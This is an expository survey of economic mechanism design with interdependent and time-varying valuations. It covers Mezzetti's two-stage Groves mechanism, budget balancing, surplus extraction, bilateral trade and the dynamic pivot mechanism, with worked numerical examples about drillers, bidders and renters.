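Claudio Mezzetti, an economist then at the University of North Carolina, presented an efficient truthful mechanism for interdependent valuations at a conference in Milan in September 2002. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, pointed out that the impossibility results implicitly assume that agents can't observe what the decision turned out to be worth to them. If they can, and the organiser settles the transfers only after they have done so, an efficient truthful mechanism exists however many signals each agent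 has. This restores the existence half of a characterization, but the uniqueness half generally fails because the same decision rule can leave agents with very different gains.

### Paying driller 1 what driller 2 earned

In the earlier drilling example, only driller 1 has tested the tract, and a good test result means that driller 2 should get the rights:

| Test result | Worth of the rights to driller 1 | Worth of the rights to driller 2 |
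|---|---|---|
| 0.8 units | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 units | 1.4 | 1.6 |

No one-stage transfers can make driller 1 report honestly in both cases. Suppose instead that when driller 2 gets the rights, the seller waits until driller 2 has sold the oil, asks how much profit it made, and pays that amount to driller 1. Driller 1 then prefers to keep the rights after finding 0.8 units, since it earns 0.6 instead of receiving 0.4, and to give them up after finding 1.2 units, since it receives 1.6 instead of earning 1.4.

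Driller 2 pays 1.6, the profit that driller 1's reported test result predicts. Driller 2's report of its own profit does not affect this payment, so driller 2 has no reason to lie about that profit. When both are honest, driller 2's payment equals what driller 1 receives.

Mezzetti (2003), in *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, works through a version of this example with different costs. The scheme works because a false test result can affect who drills but not how much oil driller 2 finds.

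### The two-stage Groves mechanism

The general mechanism has four steps. An agent's *experienced payoff* is the value the decision turns out to have for that agent, before any transfer.

1. Agents report their types. Call the reports r.
2. The organiser carries out x*(r), the decision that would be efficient if the reports were true.
3. Each agent j experiences the payoff v_j(x*(r), θ), which depends on everyone's true types, and reports it as π_j.
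4. Agent i receives t_i = Σ_{j≠i} π_j + h_i(r_−i).

As in the original Groves formula, h_i can be anything that agent i's reports don't affect.

To show that honesty is an ex post equilibrium, start with the second report. Agent i's transfer doesn't depend on π_i, so an honest π_i is as good as any other. Now consider the first report, and suppose that the others are honest at both stages. If agent i's report leads to decision x, the others experience and report v_j(x, θ), and agent i's utility is

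v_i(x, θ) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x, θ) + h_i(θ_−i).

Agent i's payoff is the total value of decision x at the true types, plus a term that agent i can't change. If agent i's first report is honest, the organiser chooses the decision with the largest total value, so agent i can't gain by lying.

The proof doesn't use single crossing or restrict the number or distribution of an agent's signals. The mechanism therefore also works for the licence auction, where company 1 valued the licence at 8 whether it was worth 7.5 or 9.5 to company 2. If company 1 receives company 2's reported payoff whenever company 2 wins, it will want the licence when company 2's value is 7.5 and give it up when that value is 9.5.

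Experienced payoffs may also depend on luck. Driller 2 might earn more or less than the test result predicts, but driller 1 still wants to be honest as long as driller 2's profit matches that prediction on average. Mezzetti stresses that the mechanism works without anyone's signal having to become public.

The mechanism also gives agents the right incentive to collect information. Suppose the test is equally likely to give a result of 0.8 or 1.2. Without the test, the rights are worth 1 on average to either driller, but with it the better driller always gets them, which raises the average total value to 1.1. Driller 1's utility is the total value plus a constant, so driller 1 will pay for the test exactly when it costs less than 0.1. Bergemann and Välimäki had shown that, with interdependent values, efficient one-stage mechanisms lead agents to collect too much or too little information.

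The revelation principle must also change when transfers are settled after payoffs are known. With interdependent values, an agent's own payoff can reveal information about the others' signals. Mezzetti shows that agents in a direct mechanism must then report both their types and their payoffs, because type reports alone don't cover everything that can be implemented. Type reports are enough with private values, since agents learn nothing about others from their own payoffs.

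### Balancing the budget

With h_i set to zero, the mechanism pays out n − 1 times the total value, like the most expensive Groves mechanism. If types are independent, the organiser can recover exactly this amount. For two agents, let W(r) be the total value of the efficient decision according to the reports. Let A_1(r_1) be its average over agent 2's possible types, and A_2(r_2) its average over agent 1's. The transfers are

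- t_1 = π_2 − ½[W(r) − A_1(r_1) + A_2(r_2)]
- t_2 = π_1 − ½[W(r) − A_2(r_2) + A_1(r_1)].

When both agents are honest, π_1 + π_2 equals W(r) and the transfers add up to zero. Agent 1's first report affects that agent's own charge, but W(r) and A_1(r_1) cancel on average over agent 2's types. Honesty is therefore best only on average, as in the Arrow mechanism. The budget may not balance if either agent lies.

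### Buyers who never find out

All this requires agents to learn their payoffs while the organiser can still adjust the transfers. A buyer who can't tell a genuine old watch from a good copy may never learn which one they bought, even if they care a great deal. The seller could then have invented everything in the buyer's second report.

Other payoffs take decades to appear. An oil field may produce for thirty years, and a driller that owes money at the end may no longer exist. The organiser could settle the transfers earlier using a forecast, but someone has to make that forecast, and the agents who know most about the field have a stake in the result.

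### A good with many prices

A small example shows how uniqueness fails. A seller owns a good and knows its quality θ, a number between 0 and 1. The good is worth 2θ to the seller and θ + 0.5 to the only buyer, who doesn't know θ. A sale is efficient if θ is at most 0.5.

In a one-stage mechanism, the seller must receive exactly 1 more for selling the good than for keeping it, because the seller must be indifferent when θ is 0.5. A buyer wouldn't agree to pay that price, because whenever the good is for sale, it is worth at most 1 to the buyer and usually less.

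Suppose instead that the organiser waits for the buyer's reported payoff π and pays the seller

απ + (1 − α).

An honest buyer reports θ + 0.5. By selling, the seller therefore gains

α(θ + 0.5) + (1 − α) − 2θ = (2 − α)(0.5 − θ).

For every α below 2, this is positive when θ is below 0.5 and negative when θ is above 0.5. The seller therefore sells exactly when a sale is efficient, so every such α gives an efficient and truthful mechanism.

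The buyer's payment must not depend on the buyer's own second report, or the buyer would claim to be disappointed. The organiser can charge the buyer α(r + 0.5) + (1 − α), where r is the quality that the seller reported. The budget then balances when both are honest. At θ = 0.2, the sale creates a total gain of 0.3, and α determines how the two divide it:

| α | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
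| 0 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first row is the one-stage price of 1, and the second is the two-stage Groves mechanism. Both sides gain in the third row, whose mechanism resembles the sale of a company where the owner takes part of the price as a share of later profits. Here, though, the share exceeds the whole payoff and the fixed part is negative.

The organiser doesn't have to use a straight line. For any gain g(θ) that is never negative, the organiser can work out θ from the buyer's reported payoff, pay the seller 2θ + g(θ) if θ is at most 0.5, and impose a heavy fine if it is higher. Sellers of low-quality goods gain g(θ) by selling, so they sell, and the fine deters the others. Efficiency and honesty here require only that the seller's gain not be negative, whereas a one-stage mechanism fixes that gain at every quality.

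### Why the decision rule no longer fixes the payoffs

The envelope argument explains the difference. Suppose agent i's type is a single number, and let τ_i be i's transfer as a function of the first reports and the others' second reports. Hold the others' types fixed, and let U_i be agent i's utility when everyone is honest. Where the derivatives exist,

dU_i/dθ_i = ∂v_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j≠i} (∂τ_i/∂π_j)(∂v_j/∂θ_i).

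The first term is the effect of i's type on i's own valuation of the decision. A one-stage mechanism has only this term, as *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* (2021) shows for auctions, so payoff equivalence holds.

The second term appears because agent i's true type affects what the others experience and report, even if i's first report stays the same. The designer chooses how strongly the transfer responds to those reports. In the example, the seller has no use for the good after selling it, so the first term is zero. The buyer's payoff rises one for one with θ, and the transfer rises by α for each unit of the buyer's payoff, so the slope is α, which the decision rule doesn't determine.

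With private values, ∂v_j/∂θ_i is zero, so the second term vanishes. The Green-Laffont theorem then also applies to two-stage mechanisms. An agent who pretends to be another type can also report the payoff that type would have experienced, and the others' payoffs will not reveal the lie. The organiser could therefore calculate all the second reports from the first ones without changing anyone's incentives. The result is a one-stage mechanism, which must be a Groves mechanism if the set of valuations is large enough.

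### When uniqueness survives

Waiting for payoffs doesn't always create this freedom. In the licence example, company 2's findings are public, and the licence is worth

p_1 + 1 + c_1/2 to company 1 and 6.5 + c_1/2 to company 2.

Company 1 should win if p_1 is above 5.5. Suppose that, whatever c_1 is, p_1 could be any number in an interval around 5.5.

If company 1 wins, company 2 experiences nothing that depends on company 1's findings. Any winning type can therefore imitate any other, so they must all receive the same transfer k. If company 2 wins, its payoff reveals c_1 but not p_1. The transfer to company 1 can then depend on c_1, so call it T(c_1). But when p_1 is 5.5, company 1 must be indifferent between winning and losing, which gives

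T(c_1) = 6.5 + c_1/2 + k.

This transfer is company 2's payoff plus a constant, as in the two-stage Groves mechanism, and no other transfers work. If c_1 were company 1's only signal, the designer could choose the slope of T freely. But company 1 also has the signal p_1, and the types with p_1 close to 5.5 fix T at every value of c_1.

The designer's freedom in choosing transfers therefore depends on what the other agents can learn from their payoffs. In the sale of the good, the buyer learns everything the seller knew. In the licence auction, company 2 learns only about demand, and company 1's private cost advantage is enough to make the transfers unique.

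### Taking the whole surplus

Settling transfers after payoffs are known can also let a seller take all or almost all of the surplus in an auction where the buyers' signals are independent. Mezzetti (2009) gives conditions for this in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, a companion paper on surplus extraction. Crémer and McLean's side bets needed correlated signals. With independent signals, payoff equivalence would rule out full extraction in a one-stage mechanism.

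In the earlier auction, the valuations are θ_1 + θ_2/2 and θ_2 + θ_1/2. If the signals are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, the generalized Vickrey auction raises 5 on average, and no efficient, voluntary one-stage mechanism raises more.

If transfers can wait until payoffs are known, the seller can charge the winner the full valuation computed from the reports. The winner then uses the item and reports its value. If this differs from the computed valuation, the seller fines the loser 10. Suppose bidder 1's signal is 8 and they report 7. With probability 0.7 they win and save 1. With probability 0.3 they lose, and bidder 2 then reports a value that differs from the computed valuation, so bidder 1 is fined 10. The lie therefore saves bidder 1 0.7 on average but adds an expected fine of 3.

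The same fine deters every other lie. Reporting r instead of a higher signal θ saves a bidder (θ − r)r/10 on average but adds an expected fine of 10 − r. Since θ and r are at most 10, the saving never exceeds the expected fine. Overstating the signal only raises the price and risks a fine. Honest bidders gain nothing, and the seller's revenue averages 8.33, the item's full average value to the winner.

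Here, reporting honestly is a bidder's best strategy only on average over the rival's possible signals. A bidder with a signal of 8 who knew that the rival's signal was 3 would report 3.01, win and avoid any check.

Mezzetti gives a necessary and sufficient condition for full extraction: roughly, the others' payoff reports must have some chance of exposing any lie that might be profitable. Full extraction is impossible if an agent has a signal, such as p_1 in the licence auction, that affects nobody else's valuation.

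### A second report that costs nothing

In the two-stage Groves mechanism, agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth in their second report. Driller 2 therefore loses nothing by always reporting a profit of zero. Driller 1 will then expect no payment for giving up the rights, and so will claim to have found 0.8 units whatever the test shows. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is another equilibrium, and the wrong driller gets the larger field.

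Indifference also makes collusion easy. Driller 2 could report a profit of 100 instead of 1.6 without losing money, and split the seller's money with driller 1.

Nath and Zoeter (2013), in *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, addressed the indifference by adding a penalty. The organiser predicts each agent's payoff from the first reports, and agent i pays a penalty if π_i differs from the prediction. For example, the transfer could be

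t_i = Σ_{j≠i} π_j + h_i(r_−i) − [π_i − v_i(x*(r), r)]².

If everyone was honest in the first stage, the predicted payoff equals the true one, and an agent who reports anything else in the second stage pays a penalty. Honesty at both stages is still an equilibrium, because an honest agent never pays the penalty and it can only lower a liar's utility. Nath and colleagues later extended the idea to repeated decisions and noted that any non-negative penalty works if it is zero only when the report matches the prediction.

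But drillers avoid the penalty by matching the first reports, which may be false. Suppose driller 1 has found 0.8 units but reports 1.2. Driller 2 gets the rights and earns only 0.4, although the first reports imply 1.6. Driller 2 can avoid the penalty only by reporting 1.6, and driller 1 then receives 1.6 instead of the 0.6 that an honest report would have brought. In Mezzetti's mechanism, driller 2 could report 0.4 without loss, and driller 1 would not gain by lying.

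Nath and colleagues acknowledge that honesty can break down in this way when the first reports are public, and their mechanism keeps them secret. Secrecy doesn't help in the drilling example. Driller 2 gets the rights only if driller 1 has reported 1.2, so driller 2 can work out what the organiser expects. Secrecy is more useful when many reports lead to the same decision and several agents' signals affect each payoff, because an agent then can't easily detect a lie or work out the prediction.

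The penalty can also fall on honest agents when luck affects payoffs. A driller who finds less oil than an honest test predicted would have to pay for reporting it. The two-stage Groves mechanism avoids this problem because agents never pay for their own second report.

### Trade between two people who know different things

A seller who knows more than the buyer about a good often can't sell it in a one-stage mechanism, even when a sale would benefit both. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, use an example from Roger Myerson's textbook:

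| Quality | Probability | Worth to the seller | Worth to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 40 | 50 |
| Low | 0.8 | 20 | 30 |

A sale is always efficient, so the seller must receive the same price for either quality. A seller of a high-quality good will not accept less than 40, but the buyer's average value across the two qualities is only 34.

If the organiser waits until the payoffs are known, the seller can receive the buyer's reported payoff minus a discount of anywhere from 0 to 10. The buyer pays the value predicted by the seller's first report, minus the same discount. Both are willing to take part and the budget balances. The seller's incentive to be honest is weak, though, because the first report affects only what the buyer pays. The seller loses nothing by calling every good high-quality, and the buyer would then pay at least 40 for goods worth 30.

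Kunimoto and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient bilateral trade via two-stage mechanisms*, showed that the two-stage Groves mechanism always allows efficient and voluntary trade when only the seller has private information. In their example where both sides have private information, it never does.

Suppose a seller has signal θ_1 and a buyer has signal θ_2, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The good is worth θ_1 + θ_2/2 to the seller and θ_2 + θ_1/5 to the buyer, so trade is efficient if θ_2 is at least 1.6θ_1. The two-stage Groves mechanism gives each agent the total value minus a charge, and to balance the budget the average charges must add up to the average total value. That average is at least 0.75, the good's average worth to the seller. But a seller with a signal of 1 never trades and so will not accept any charge, and a buyer with a signal of 0 expects a total value of 0.5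 and will accept a charge of at most 0.5. The charges they will accept are therefore too small to balance the budget.

A *shoot-the-liar* mechanism does better. If there is trade, the buyer pays the full value predicted from the first reports. The seller receives the buyer's reported payoff if it matches the prediction, and pays a fine if it doesn't. If there is no trade, the seller reports what the good turned out to be worth, and the buyer pays a fine if this contradicts the buyer's first report.

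A fine of 1 is enough here. If a buyer with a signal of 0.8 reports 0.6, trade takes place with probability 0.375, and the buyer saves 0.2 when it does, or 0.075 on average. But with probability 0.625 the seller keeps the good and discovers the lie. The seller ends up with all the gains from trade, and the buyer is no worse off than by staying away.

The mechanism needs every type of buyer except the highest to have some chance of not trading. If the weights are swapped, so that the buyer's signal counts for one fifth in the seller's valuation and the seller's signal counts for half in the buyer's, a buyer with any signal above 0.625 should always trade. That buyer can understate their signal slightly without being detected, because the seller never keeps the good and so never receives the payoff that would reveal the lie.

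A fixed price, which is a simpler mechanism, sometimes works instead. If the seller's signal has a weight of 3 in the buyer's valuation and the buyer's signal has a weight of 1/2 in the seller's, trade is always efficient. Kunimoto and Zhang point out that both sides will then accept a price of 1.25.

The shoot-the-liar result also holds for much smaller weights, as long as both are positive and the buyer's signal has at least as much weight in the seller's valuation as the seller's signal has in the buyer's. With weights of zero, values are private, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out efficient, voluntary trade without outside money. An arbitrarily small dependence is therefore enough to reverse that conclusion, which is a reason to be cautious about the mechanism. If both weights are 0.001, a buyer who understates their signal by 0.2 changes the seller's predicted payoff by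 0.0002, which a real seller would never notice.

*Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2025) studies agents who learn only part of the relevant information from their payoffs. The paper proposes an approximate version of the shoot-the-liar mechanism and identifies a condition under which it makes voluntary trade nearly efficient. It also characterizes when a two-stage mechanism can make trade exactly efficient. This result establishes when such a mechanism exists for a buyer and a seller, but a counterpart of the Green-Laffont theorem would also have to describe all the mechanisms that work.

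### Checking reports against other people's signals

When the organiser can't wait for payoffs, it may be able to check an agent's report against what the others have reported. McLean and Postlewaite (2015), in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, propose a mechanism that also has two stages, but both come before the decision. In the first stage, agents report their signals about an uncertain fact, and the organiser publishes the probabilities that follow from the reports. In the second, agents report what each decision is worth to them given those probabilities, and the organiser runs a pivot mechanism.

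By the second stage, values are private, because agents can now work out their own valuations without one another's signals. The difficulty is in the first stage, where a bidder might give a pessimistic report to lower everyone's valuation and therefore the price.

In McLean and Postlewaite's example, three bidders want an item whose value depends on which of two equally likely states is true. Each bidder has a signal that is more likely than not to identify the state correctly. The organiser pays a reward to each bidder whose report agrees with the majority. Since the signals tend to agree, a bidder has the best chance of the reward by reporting honestly.

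Suppose each bidder's value for the item differs by 10 between the two states. The reward can be much smaller if the signals are very accurate:

| Accuracy of each signal | Upper limit on the average gain from a lie | Increase in the chance of a reward from honesty | Sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

With accurate signals, the other two bidders usually agree about the state, so a single lie hardly changes the published probabilities. McLean and Postlewaite call such a bidder *informationally small*. An agent's informational size is the smallest number ε such that, for any signal they receive and any lie they tell, they assign a probability of at most ε to shifting the published probabilities by more than ε. The shift is the sum of the absolute changes across all states. In the example, each bidder's informational size is about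 0.2 with 90% accuracy and 0.02 with 99% accuracy.

The approach doesn't require anyone to observe a payoff, and agents have much less to report. With m possible states and k possible decisions, an agent's second report contains k numbers, whereas a one-stage mechanism would need a value for each of the m × k combinations. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023) also uses rewards for signals and then a pivot mechanism, in this case to assign goods to buyers.

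But like the side bets, the rewards work only if signals are correlated, and reporting those signals honestly is best only on average. The rewards are not unique here either, since any reward above the minimum works.

### No complete list

Recent work has added mechanisms and conditions for particular problems, without producing a general characterization for one-shot decisions:

- *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) considers agents who may not have thought of every relevant event. This makes their values interdependent, but an efficient mechanism exists because agents can report less awareness than they have and never more. As in Mezzetti's mechanism, the organiser sets the transfers after a second round of reports about payoffs.
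- *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets* (2026) proposes a mechanism in which participants first report the probabilities of their possible types and later the types that occur. Honesty is a dominant strategy in the second stage, and an equilibrium strategy in the first.
- Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *Locally robust implementation of efficient bilateral trade with correlated beliefs*, derive a condition on welfare that any efficient trading mechanism must meet when there are finitely many types.
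- Liu, Lu and Shi (2026), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, let the buyer learn their signal before the seller does. With private values, this is enough to make efficient trade possible with a balanced budget if the seller agrees to take part before learning their own signal. With interdependent values it may not be, depending on how the seller's cost responds to the buyer's signal.

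A general list of efficient two-stage mechanisms would have to cover both the good, where any non-negative gain for the seller is possible, and the licence, where the transfers are unique up to a constant. The possible transfers depend on which lies the others' payoffs would reveal, and that varies with the valuation functions.

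## Types that change over time, 2007 onwards

Cavallo (2008), in *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design*, shows how one decision can affect the next with the example of a city that lends its mobile health clinic to one of five neighbourhoods each week. A visit may meet most of a neighbourhood's needs, which makes another visit worth less, or more residents may learn that the clinic exists, which makes another visit worth more. The city therefore has to ask for new reports every week and consider later weeks when it uses them to choose a neighbourhood.

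If values are private, both halves of the Green-Laffont theorem carry over to problems where types change over time. But uniqueness applies to each agent's expected total payment over time, and the payments in individual periods can vary. With interdependent values, efficient truthful mechanisms exist under several different assumptions, but the literature has no general list of them comparable to the Groves family.

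### A decision every period

At the start of each period, agent i privately learns a type θ_i. The agents report, the mechanism makes a decision x, and agent i gets v_i(x, θ_i) + t_i. Agent i's type in the next period is θ_i′. Types follow a *Markov process*, and the probabilities of θ_i′ depend only on θ_i and x, not on anything earlier or on the other agents' types. Money or value that arrives one period later counts δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1.

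An efficient mechanism maximizes the expected discounted total of everyone's values. If W(θ) is the largest total that the agents can expect from now on, then

W(θ) = max_x { Σ_j v_j(x, θ_j) + δE[W(θ′) | x, θ] },

and the efficient decision x*(θ) is the one that reaches this maximum. It may give up some value today to get more later.

Repeating a one-shot Groves mechanism every period does not guarantee truthful bidding. Suppose three astronomers each need a telescope for one week, for projects worth 10, 8 and 4. Each week of delay halves a project's value, so δ is ½ and the efficient schedule takes the most valuable project first. In a weekly second-price auction, the astronomer with the best project could bid 10, pay 8 for the first week and gain 2. By bidding 7 instead, they would lose the first week but win the second at a price of 4, gaining 6, which is worth 3 at the start. The best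 project would then be delayed by a week, reducing the total value from 15 to 14.

A price of 8 is too high because going first only delays the others by a week. On their own, they would get 8 + 4/2 = 10, and the delay halves this, so they lose 5. If the observatory charges 5 for the first week and, by the same calculation, 2 for the second, the astronomer with the best project gains 5 by going first and only 4 by waiting. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, work through a general version of this scheduling problem. All the private information arrives at the start, so the observatory could also sell every week in a single auction. They point out that a one-shot mechanism necessarily fails if agents keep learning things that matter for later decisions.

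### Honesty when the future is still open

The usual standard of honesty for these problems is *within-period ex post incentive compatibility*. It requires that, after any history and at any profile of current types, honesty is best for each agent as long as the others are honest. The agent may know everything about the present but can't know how types will change, so an agent who learns something new next month may still wish they had reported differently today.

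In a one-shot problem with private values, the ex post condition is equivalent to dominant strategies. Cavallo explains that this is no longer true over time. Suppose Ann and Ben must book either a large or a small hall today for a concert next week. The small hall is worth 6 to Ann and nothing to Ben. The large one is worth nothing to Ann, and 10 to Ben if his choir can come. Ben knows the choir will come with probability 0.9 but reports 0.1. Next week, the mechanism will pay Ann whatever value Ben then reports.

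If Ann is honest, she gets the small hall and gains 6. If she claims that the large hall is worth 7 to her, the mechanism books it, and she expects to receive 9 next week. She gains from lying only because Ben has lied. In a one-shot problem, Ann's transfer would depend on Ben's report, and it wouldn't matter to her whether the report was true. Here it matters because Ben's next report will reflect whether his choir really comes.

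### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Let W_−i(θ_−i) be the largest total value that the other agents could expect from now on if agent i were absent. In the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki, agent i receives

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*(r), r_j) + δE[W_−i(θ_−i′) | x*(r), r_−i] − W_−i(r_−i).

The first two terms are what the others get from today's decision plus the best they could do without i from tomorrow on. The last term is the best they could do without i from today on. The difference is the loss i causes them by influencing today's decision. This difference is never positive, so agents never receive money and the organiser never runs a deficit.

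To see why honesty is best, suppose that agent i will be honest from tomorrow and will then expect W(θ′) − W_−i(θ_−i′) in total. If i's report today leads to decision x, the two terms in W_−i(θ_−i′) cancel, and i expects

Σ_j v_j(x, θ_j) + δE[W(θ′) | x, θ] − W_−i(θ_−i).

The first two terms are the total value of x, which x*(θ) maximizes, and agent i can't affect the last term. An honest agent therefore also expects W(θ) − W_−i(θ_−i) from today, which is what the agent adds to everyone's total value. This is never negative, so agents are willing to stay after any history. The organiser only has to commit to the current period's transfers.

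A repeated auction shows how these prices differ from one-shot ones. Suppose a town rents out a market stall every year and δ is ½. A baker knows that the stall is worth 8 a year to her, and a florist knows that it is worth 5 a year to him. A cook is equally likely to value it at 0 or 10 a year, and would find out which by renting it for a year. The baker should have the stall. Without her, the town would try the cook for a year and then keep the cook or switch to the florist, for an expected discounted total of 12.5. The baker's rent is the equivalent yearly amount, 6.25, even though neither rival expects the stall to be worth more than 5 in the coming year. The extra 1.25 is the value of being able to change tenants after the trial.

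### Both halves for private values

The dynamic pivot mechanism belongs to a larger family. Let V_−i(θ) be the total value that the others expect from now on under the efficient rule. In a *dynamic Groves mechanism*, the expected discounted total of agent i's transfers from now on is

T_i(θ) = V_−i(θ) + H_i(θ_−i),

where H_i can be any function of the others' types. If H_i is −W_−i, this is the dynamic pivot mechanism. If H_i is zero, it is the *team mechanism*, which pays each agent the others' reported values in every period.

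Cavallo was the first to prove that a mechanism is efficient and within-period ex post incentive compatible if and only if it belongs to this family. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, gives a more detailed proof that closely follows the one from 1977. It replaces an agent's valuation of a decision with the total value the agent would expect if the mechanism took that decision today and followed the efficient rule afterwards. If two reports lead to the same decision and the same probabilities for future types, they must then bring the agent the same expected total transfer. If they lead to different decisions, the expected transfers must differ by as much as the total value the other agents expect, or some type of the agent would gain by lying.

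The proof requires that the possible types include ones with almost any values today and almost any prospects for tomorrow. Yoon also adapted Carbajal's condition on kinks to the expected totals, which extends uniqueness to smaller domains. Cavallo and Yoon consider transfer rules that depend only on current reports, and Cavallo leaves dependence on past reports to later work.

Cavallo used the characterization to show that the dynamic pivot mechanism collects the most money of any efficient and truthful mechanism that no agent wants to leave. The revenue is useful to a seller, but not to a city that only wants to send its clinic to the right place. Cavallo therefore designed rebates for repeated allocations of a single item. They keep the same incentives and, in simulations, usually return most of the money.

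### The same payoff from different payments

Suppose Ann and Ben compete for an item that the town rents out for each of two weeks, with δ equal to ½. It is worth 8 and then 7 to Ann, and 5 and then 6 to Ben. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges Ann 5 in the first week and 6 in the second. The town could instead let her have the first week for free and add 10 to her bill in the second week, whether or not she wins again:

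| | Ann pays in week 1 | Ann pays in week 2 | Discounted total | Ann's discounted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Deferred payment | 0 | 16 | 8 | 3.5 |

Winning the first week costs Ann 5 in today's money under both rules. By the second week, she can no longer change the extra 10, so it doesn't affect her report. Both mechanisms are efficient and truthful, although their weekly payments differ. The town could also make the second-week bill depend on something Ben will report that week, as long as the average stays at 10. So even with private values, a dynamic counterpart of the Green-Laffont theorem can fix only expected discounted totals.

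Bergemann and Välimäki do prove that the payments are unique in every period, but they need stronger conditions:

- The mechanism is efficient and within-period ex post incentive compatible.
- No agent would rather leave, after any history and at any profile of current types.
- *Efficient exit.* An agent who can no longer affect any current or future decision neither pays nor receives anything.
- *Diverse preferences.* Each agent might be someone who will never value any decision. For every decision and every positive amount, each agent might also value that decision at that amount today and have no interest in anything else, now or later.

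The deferred payment violates two of these conditions. Ann would rather leave than pay 16 in the second week for something worth 7. And if the item were worth nothing to her in the second week, she would not affect the decision but would still owe 10.

The uniqueness proof relies on agents who care only about today, and who therefore treat today's transfer like the price in a one-shot auction. If the mechanism's price for a decision differed from the dynamic pivot price, an agent whose value lay between the two would have to take part at a loss when the mechanism charged more, or would get the decision inefficiently when it charged less. The mechanism can't undercharge today and recover the difference tomorrow, because an agent who cares only about today can accept the low price and will owe nothing afterwards. Efficient exit therefore determines when payments are made. The condition is reasonable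 if the organiser finds it hard to collect old debts, but truthfulness and efficiency don't require it.

### Payoff equivalence over time

A similar result holds if honesty is best only on average. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, derive an envelope formula for agents whose types change. With two periods and a type that is a single number in each, the slope of agent i's expected total payoff U_i is

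dU_i/dθ_i = E[ ∂v_i/∂θ_i + δ I · ∂v_i′/∂θ_i′ ],

where v_i′ is the value of the next decision and both derivatives hold the decisions fixed. The new element is the *impulse response* I, which measures how much a small change in today's type changes tomorrow's. If F is the cumulative distribution of tomorrow's type given today's, and f is its density, then I = −(∂F/∂θ_i)/f.

For example, suppose a tenant's value next year will be 0.8 times this year's value plus a random amount. The impulse response is then 0.8. If δ is ½ and the tenant is sure to keep the property for both years, a tenant whose value is 1 higher this year must expect a total payoff 1.4 higher. If next year's value were independent of this year's, the difference would be 1.

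The decision rule determines every term on the right-hand side, which contains no transfers. Segal and Toikka concluded that any two Bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms with the same decision rule give each agent the same expected payoff, up to a constant. Pavan and colleagues describe a sense in which the decision rule also determines the transfers, though not their timing, as Ann's two payment plans show. Yoon notes that this work assumes each period's type is a single number, whereas the results on dynamic Groves mechanisms also cover types with several numbers but require the stronger form of honesty.

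### Balancing the budget

The team mechanism runs a large deficit, and the dynamic pivot mechanism usually leaves a surplus. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs an efficient mechanism for private values whose transfers always add up to zero. It extends the Arrow mechanism, in which each agent receives a payment equal to the average effect of their report on everyone else, funded by the other agents.

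Repeating the Arrow mechanism every month would create a new reason to lie. The organiser's expectations of Ben in the second month depend on what he reported in the first, so he could lie in the first month to lower what he will owe Ann in the second.

Athey and Segal avoid this by paying only for changes in expectations. Suppose that before Ann reports, Ben's expected total future value is 6. If her report lowers this to 4, she pays him 2, and if it raises it to 9, he pays her 3. As long as Ann is honest, the changes her reports cause average zero, whatever Ben has said before, so he can't expect to gain by influencing these payments. Over time, the changes that Ann causes add up, on average, to her effect on Ben's total value, so she still wants what is best for both of them.

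Truthful reporting now maximizes an agent's payoff only on average. *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021) identifies such reporting as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Agents who joined willingly may also want to leave later. Bergemann and Välimäki mention that Athey and Segal can prevent this if agents are patient and their types keep changing in a suitable way.

Changing types can even help with voluntary trade. Yoon takes the earlier example of a buyer and a seller with values between 0 and 1 and repeats it over two periods, with a new good each time and no discounting. The dynamic pivot mechanism runs an average deficit of 1/6 in each period. If values in the second period are independent of those in the first, each trader expects at the start to gain 1/6 from the second period. Even the least eager traders will therefore pay an upfront fee of 1/6, and the two fees cover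 both deficits. If each trader's value stays the same, the least eager traders expect no gain from either period and won't pay a fee, so the mechanism loses an average of 1/3 over the two periods.

*On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism* (Yoon, 2015) shows that such fees can balance the budget on average if agents are patient enough and no type is permanent. Suppose each trader's value is either 0 or 1 and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. With infinitely many periods, the fees are sufficient if δ is at least about 0.83. The diverse preferences that Bergemann and Välimäki assume can prevent budget balance, because an agent who will never value any decision has no reason to pay a fee.

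### MATRIX

Dynamic pivot transfers rely on private values. Nath and colleagues developed a mechanism called MATRIX for agents whose values are interdependent and whose types change. In every period, it asks for two reports. The agents first report their types, and the mechanism chooses x*(r). They then experience the result, report their payoffs π_i, and receive

t_i = Σ_{j≠i} π_j + δE[W_−i(θ_−i′) | x*(r), r] − W_−i(r_−i) − [π_i − v_i(x*(r), r)]².

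This is the dynamic pivot transfer, except that it uses the others' experienced payoffs instead of the values implied by the first reports and adds a penalty for an inconsistent second report.

The setting is the one in which hospitals send scans to outside experts. Nath and colleagues make two assumptions about it:

- *Subset allocation.* A decision consists of selecting a group of agents, and any group is possible.
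- *Peer-influenced valuations.* A selected agent's value can depend on the types of everyone in the group, but not on the types of anyone outside it. Agents outside the group get zero.

These assumptions make it possible to say what the others could achieve without agent i. If values could depend on the skill of an expert who wasn't selected, W_−i would depend on that expert's own report.

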